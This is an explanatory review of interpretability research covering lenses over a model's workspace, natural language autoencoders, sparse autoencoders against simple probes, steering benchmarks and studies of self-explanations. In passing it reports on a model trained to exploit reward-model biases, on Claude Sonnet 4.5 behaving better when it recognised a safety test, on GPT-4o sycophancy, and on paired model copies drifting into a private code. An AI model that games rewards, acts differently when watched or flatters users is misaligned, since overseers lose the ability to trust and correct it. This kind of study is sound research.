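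The researchers handled self-repair well. They built a direction for each hidden intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. They then repeated the second swap while holding the readable part at its original value, so that later layers couldn't rebuild the concept there, and the success rate fell to 6%.

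They compare what the lens reads to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small shared store that many separate processes can use. The models' version typically holds about 25 words at once and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

### Why the lens may miss how a story gets written

One experiment on that workspace gives reason to doubt that a plot can be read off the lens. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in lens terms. Asked to name the language, the model said French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts for all these tasks, but the model used it for only some of them.

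So if "retirement" shows up in the second paragraph of the teacher's story, the model may or may not be using it to write the next sentence. A swap could settle this in a particular case. The researchers think the workspace matters when the model has to use a concept flexibly and that well-practised tasks bypass it, but they can't predict which tasks will need it.

Their results on creative writing are mixed. When they removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, over the first third of the workspace layers, the quality of Claude's stories fell only slightly, although the stories contained less language about what experiences feel like. In a separate set of fourteen tasks, where they varied the range of layers, ablation made Sonnet 4.5's sonnets much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. A sonnet has to follow strict rules as well as make sense, which could explain the difference.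 The story test was also only a control for an experiment on descriptions of experience, and a grader's opinion of quality may not show whether the plot had become more conventional.

The lens can also identify only concepts that have a one-token name, and it doesn't show how they relate. From a list such as "teacher", "headmaster" and "anger", a reader can't tell who is angry with whom. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers also don't know what causes a concept to enter the workspace.

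*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside reviewer at Anthropic's request, reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer found the evidence for some such working memory overwhelming, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so those prompts gave weaker evidence that the model took two steps. The reviewer also concludes that the lens finds the variables a model uses, but not the algorithm that computes them.

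*Towards Surfacing Model Algorithms with Meta-Tokens* reports exceptions, in which readouts hint at the kind of processing under way. In the review's preliminary example, Chinese characters for "what does this mean" appeared while Qwen was reading ambiguous sentences.

*J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a small test on a much older model, in which the lens did worse in all 11 layers than the logit lens, a simpler method that skips the averaging step and converts each activation directly into word scores. The test used 30 passages and then 150, while Anthropic used a thousand. The smaller number probably doesn't explain the failure, since the reviewer got good results with ten. The method may suit larger models better.

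### The J++ lens and longer stretches of text

The J++ lens is meant to reduce the noise. The original lens gives every position in its thousand passages equal weight, so a few positions can distort the average. If 95 positions each contribute 1 and five each contribute 50, those five supply almost three-quarters of the total. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learn how much weight to give each one. In practice, this weighting mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts.

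They also change how the derivatives are calculated, following an earlier variant called the R-lens, and filter out words that keep appearing for no good reason. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either of the other two. They ask readers to treat these results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The J++ lens still outputs a list of single words, so it doesn't solve the problem of the angry headmaster.

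Both lenses also read one token at a time. A simple way to cover a longer text is to combine the readouts, as *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) does for written reasoning. It divides each text into five equal stretches and looks for the words that stand out in each stretch at each layer. For the teacher's story, this would reduce 800 lists per layer to five. The stretches depend only on length, so they would match Benzon's five segments only by luck, but a researcher could divide the story by those segments instead.

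### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders could at least report that the headmaster is angry with the teacher, because they describe an activation in full sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert the activation from a single token into the prompt of the model copy that describes it, and score the second copy's reconstruction by the share of variance explained:

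$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could raise this score by using a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions became gibberish while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They later checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

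The researchers also tested whether a description is related to what the model writes next. For the carrot couplet, they edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. Claude Opus 4.6 then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

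In a more practical case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training didn't reduce the rate. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. For the teacher's story, a reader could reasonably trust "a teacher near the end of her career" but should doubt "a letter dated 4 May".

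Those error rates concern the text, which anyone can check, but a statement about what the model is about to do can't be checked directly. Such statements need particular care with stories, because the prompt for the initial summaries asked Opus 4.5 to identify what a language model would use to predict the next words and suggested "narrative momentum" as one thing to consider. Training therefore gave the describing copy practice in guessing where a text is going. If it mentions retirement in the second paragraph, it may have found retirement in the activation, or it may have found only a pension letter and inferred the retirement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it could make such inferences. An edit like the one from "rabbit" to "mouse" would help distinguish the two cases.

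Each description is about 500 tokens long. Describing every token of an 800-token story at one layer would produce about 400,000 tokens, or 300,000 words for a 600-word story. The researchers consider the method impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, which rules out novels. The method also can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model follows.

### Giving the reading to AI agents

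An AI agent could read 300,000 words about how a model wrote two pages, which hardly anyone would do. The misaligned model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their agents to investigate was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers had trained it to exploit known faults in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. One such fault was that the reward model supposedly gave recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations across the response. Some of these descriptions mentioned reward model biases, which gave the agent the reason for the behaviour.

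Unlike sparse autoencoders, the descriptions reliably helped agents find this root cause, but they did not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours. When agents could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, searching alone worked well and the descriptions were almost a distraction. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the reward model.

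This investigation had a known answer. An agent's answer to why a teacher retires is harder to grade, and the agent would probably need to read graphs as well as descriptions. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes an attempt to automate reading attribution graphs. The evidence so far comes from short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, and the method doesn't yet cover how attention patterns are computed.

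Agents also depend on feature labels, which people get wrong even in easy cases. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they thought one feature represented any sum that ends in 5, but it represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They could correct this because they had tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every sentence about regret, so an agent checking a label for regret would have to rely on a sample. It could still test the label on far more sentences than a person would, as Goodfire's agents do for neurons.

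### Explanations nobody can read in full

Even if the agents succeeded, their explanation of the story might be accurate but far too long for anyone to follow. Ameisen and colleagues remark that in future it may be enough for features to be interpretable to an AI. Whether such an explanation would count as understanding depends partly on what people can do with it. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares current practice to growing tomatoes. A gardener can water and weed successfully and still wonder "how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

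Length alone seems a poor reason to reject an explanation. Few people could hold all of *The Cambridge Grammar* in mind, but a reader can look up any rule, follow it and compare it with real sentences. An explanation of a model could be useful in the same way if an agent could write a paragraph answering a question about the retirement, then show a doubtful reader the features and connections behind any sentence in it.

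A person can't use this kind of spot check for some questions. To say that nothing else in the model contributed to the retirement, the agent would have to examine everything else, and a person could only trust that it had. The agent is itself a language model that nobody can fully explain. A step might also depend on a concept that no person has, and then looking it up wouldn't help.

People could still test whether the long explanation contains real knowledge. They could give one agent the explanation and another only the texts of a hundred stories by the same model. Both agents would then predict, before the experiment was run, how suppressing a particular feature would change the endings of stories neither had seen. If the first agent did much better, people would have good reason to rely on it to diagnose and repair the model, which is what Benzon meant by understanding. Gao's aim of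 fully understanding how networks work would be harder to claim, because the person questioning the agent would know the answers without being able to work them out.

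## Whether looking inside answers the questions people ask

Few people who use a chatbot ask how its network works. A novelist might ask why the model killed the hero in the last chapter, a cyclist with a slipping chain might ask whether step four of the repair guide is right, and a student writing about Betelgeuse might ask whether the model made up the star's distance.

A cyclist who asks a model how to fix a slipping chain can check the instruction "turn the screw clockwise" without an explanation of the model. The instruction is right if the chain stops slipping, or at least if the manufacturer's manual gives the same instruction. A model can produce a wrong instruction through an orderly computation, so an attribution graph wouldn't show whether clockwise is correct.

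The student is asking both whether the distance is correct and whether the model invented it. A good astronomical source would settle the first question as far as it can be settled, since published estimates for Betelgeuse differ by more than 100 light years. The second depends on what happened inside the model, where the features for known names might help. For an essay, the source matters more, because a model can remember an outdated figure or invent a correct one by luck.

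The novelist's question is more ambiguous. She may want an interpretation, such as that the ending follows from the hero's oath in chapter two never to abandon a friend, which she can find in the text. Or she may want to know what in her instructions led to the hero's death. To test this, she could generate the chapter twenty times with the word "tragic" in the prompt and twenty times without it. If the hero dies in 16 of the chapters with the word and 4 of those without it, she has found a cause without looking at any activations. She needs to examine the model's internals only if she wants to know how the word, or the oath, brought about the death.

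*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of explanations that are easy to confuse. A faithful explanation reflects what the model computed, a plausible one makes sense to a reader, and a useful one helps the reader do something. "He died because of his oath" is plausible, and it could help the novelist revise chapter two, even if the oath had no effect on what the model wrote. But a persuasive, unfaithful explanation can also give people unjustified confidence.

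*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) makes another useful distinction, between explaining a single output and explaining a model's inner workings. The novelist, the cyclist and the student each ask about one output. Research on inner workings could still help them indirectly, by giving developers better tools for finding and fixing faults.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

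A tool that helps developers should beat simpler tools on some task they care about. Google DeepMind now tells researchers to try the simplest methods first, partly because of disappointing results from March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect users who make harmful requests of a model, including disguised ones.

They trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with disguises that had not appeared in training. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the main words in a dangerous instruction. The measure was the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

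$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}})$$

An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where guessing would score 0.5. A probe that used a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a few meaningful features should be less likely than thousands of raw numbers to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction had evidently lost something relevant. "Harmful intent" may also be a vague mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect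 autoencoder might have no small set of features for it.

The probe, which did best in this test, also reads the model's activations. The result therefore counts against sparse autoencoders, but if anything it favours looking inside the model, since a probe takes little enough compute to run on every request.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find one fault in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this, which made the comparison fairer and probably improved the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods are about as good at finding such faults. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers admit that they had repeatedly been misled by promising improvements, which disappeared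 each time they tried hard to find a strong alternative method.

Steering has had a similar test. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took lists of 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features and tried to make two Gemma 2 models bring each concept into their answers to ordinary requests. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the request ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

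$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. This rule is sensible because strong steering can easily produce an answer that is full of the concept but otherwise useless. For each method that adds a direction, the researchers used five requests to choose the best strength and another five to test it. They also measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. The table gives averages over the models and layers.

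| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

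A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection. It could use patterns typical of the language model that wrote the test passages, but so could the other methods. Using labelled examples to choose features greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' poor results partly to the labels, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. The answers were also at most 128 tokens long, so the test provides little evidence about steering a plot. Even so, asking the model to keep the hero alive is the obvious first step for a novelist who wants that outcome.

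### How the 2026 results change this

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought better labels would help. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and compared the features active in each post with the tags users had given it, such as "baseball". They discarded rare tags and features with little apparent effect on the output, kept up to 50 of the best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

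This is an improvement, but the comparison slightly favours Jørgensen and Hansen's method. AxBench sampled its concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen picked the features that matched best. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that they were easier, while the LoRA score came from the old ones. Their method also needs labelled text, and one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders was that they didn't. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to a model and see more use for it in research than in products.

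*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and examines why they disagree about whether the method is useful. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Autoencoder features look good compared with a classifier that reads only the last token, but less so compared with one that learns which tokens to read.

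The goal also matters, because information that one application needs can interfere with another. In a test of making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language, a difference between average activations scored 84.5 and an autoencoder-based version scored 42.3, though the two used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. In a search engine, removing the features for language helped match texts across languages.

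A more basic doubt is whether these features are the model's own. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. The method may work better on real activations, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the right features.

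Being able to steer a model doesn't guarantee an explanation of its behavior either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, from research by Makelov and others, in which an edit changed a model's answer by sending a signal through a pathway the model normally doesn't use. The edit worked but didn't reveal how the model had reached its original answer. Similarly, a developer who found a direction that kept the novelist's hero alive might still not know why the model had written his death.

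### What developers have gained

Developers often start with a different problem, in which they know something is wrong with a model but not what it is. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a similar exercise. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to identify it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

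The exercise showed that people can use the tools in an investigation, but not that they need them, because, as the DeepMind team objected, some solutions relied mostly on searching the training data. A company investigating its own model usually has that data, so the objection matters less to Anthropic than to an outside inspector.

Since then, Anthropic has used internal methods on faults that nobody planted, such as the Russian answers of an early Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to behave better when it recognised a safety test. A search might have found the badly translated examples behind the Russian answers, but only if someone had already suspected they existed. Internal methods probably help most when nobody has such a suspicion. Probes don't have this advantage, because someone has to think of harmful intent before they can build a probe for it.

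Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would reliably find most of a model's faults before release. That is much broader than the cases so far, which are individual diagnoses and don't show how many faults the same tools missed.

### Potts's replies to the sceptics

Christopher Potts, who doubted Cammarata's claims about neurons and worked on AxBench, nonetheless firmly defends the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), he answers six objections that he often hears.

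Some sceptics think good models are bound to be too complex to understand. Potts replies that people built these networks, that the networks are closed and deterministic, and that biologists haven't given up on a harder job. This is a good argument for trying, but it doesn't address the worry that a faithful explanation might be too long for anyone to use. Potts also accepts that current approaches may not be the ones that succeed.

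Others say that engineers need results more than understanding, which Potts compares to telling structural engineers that they can do without models of wind. He says that people who complain that the field only analyses models and never improves them are defining it too narrowly, by leaving the improvements out. He points out that Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysis to find a better image classifier in 2013, and that the discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for another type of language model.

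Potts also counts informal study of how networks learn and behave as interpretability. By that definition, he is surely right that interpretability has contributed to most major advances, but someone who doubts the value of circuits and sparse autoencoders can still agree with him.

The fifth objection comes from Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Potts replies that interpretability can lead to simple methods too. Researchers who studied how models represent word positions found schemes that work for much longer texts, and more computing power alone would not have fixed the old one.

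Potts concedes the most on safety. In 2025, a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later training and the instructions the model receives. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit to notice or fix the problem. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to offer. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, while investing in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

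Anthropic's later investigations weaken that concession somewhat. Detecting that a model has recognised a test is close to what Potts wanted the long-term investment to achieve. His advice to the field still seems sound, especially to study things people care about and to look beyond AI safety.

### Having the model explain itself

The novelist is unlikely to read an attribution graph, but she would be willing to ask the model a second question. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model use such conversations to teach users about itself. It would infer what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer explanations without waiting for the right question, to help the user better understand how it behaves.

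Earlier research had taught grandmasters new ideas from the chess program AlphaZero. In one example, Kim and colleagues imagine a version that can talk, and that notices when a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It could then set puzzles slightly harder than the player can already solve. A model talking with the novelist might likewise find out whether she objects to the death itself or only to its suddenness, and answer accordingly.

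The proposal has an obvious weakness. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a fluent account need not reflect the computations behind an output, and that a model can make things up about itself as it does about anything else. When the novelist asks about the hero, the model can use the chapter's text to produce a sensible reading of the oath, as a critic would, whether or not the oath influenced the ending. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reports evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states, so it would be wrong to dismiss everything a model says about itself. But some ability to introspect is far from enough to make its account of a plot reliable.

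Users can test such an account without special tools. If the model writes that the oath led to the death, the novelist can delete the oath and have the model regenerate the ending several times. If the hero dies just as often, the oath wasn't necessary. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers go further by changing a model's activations during a conversation and asking it to describe the effects, much as a neurosurgeon talks to a patient who is awake during an operation. A deceptive model would have to keep its account consistent with changes that the researchers had made themselves.

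Kim and colleagues accept that conversation is unsuitable for ruling out deception or fully explaining a mechanism. It is also hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method. Two novelists could ask about the same death and get different explanations. Ending each conversation with a written summary would let them compare the explanations, though a summary could repeat mistakes from the conversation.

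### Whether explanations help the people who read them

Asking users to predict what the model will do next is one way to test whether they have learned anything. Hong and Roth (2026) did this with 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and guessed its answer to an altered version, first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. For example, if the original question asked whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the altered one might ask about a sports car.

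The explanations made people much more confident but barely more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct guesses in 700. Some of that small gain may have come from looking at the questions a second time rather than from the explanations.

The participants' notes suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. One explanation mentioned a national school lunch programme for eligible pupils, and a participant correctly applied that to a question about who is guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a vivid detail misled people. An explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs convinced one participant, apparently wrongly, that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

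Studies like this are slow, so researchers often use language models in place of people. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. These gains are hard to compare with the human one because the models could decline to guess. Still, the models agreed with the human guesses only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that models can make their guesses without using the explanation. For example, a model that already knows how fast a cheetah runs can guess GPT-4's answer from that knowledge alone.

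Hong and Roth tested explanations that GPT-4 had written about itself, not explanations drawn from its activations, so their result can't show that internal explanations would fail. A faithful account might do better because it would leave out reasons that played no part in the answer, or worse if people found it harder to follow. Anthropic's written descriptions of activations have helped AI agents investigate a faulty model, but that doesn't show what a novelist or a student would make of them.

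Users can benefit from interpretability tools they never see. Someone who asks Claude a question in English now gets an answer in English, partly because a researcher read descriptions of its activations. In such cases, the tools help developers improve the product, but they don't answer any question a user has asked.

The strongest case for giving ordinary people internal explanations may be when a model makes decisions about their lives. Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models from being used for them. An applicant mainly needs to know which facts led to the refusal and whether a higher income would have changed it. A lender could find out by running altered applications through the model. A regulator could examine the model's internals to help check whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Faithfulness matters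 far more here than it does to the novelist, who loses little if a wrong explanation improves her book.

The missing experiment for the student would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give several hundred students pages about stars, some with false distances. One group would see a warning wherever the model's activations suggested that it was guessing, another would get a link to a star catalogue, and a third would get neither. The links would probably help more for famous stars. The warnings might help more with facts that are hard to look up, provided they didn't also make students trust unmarked numbers too much.
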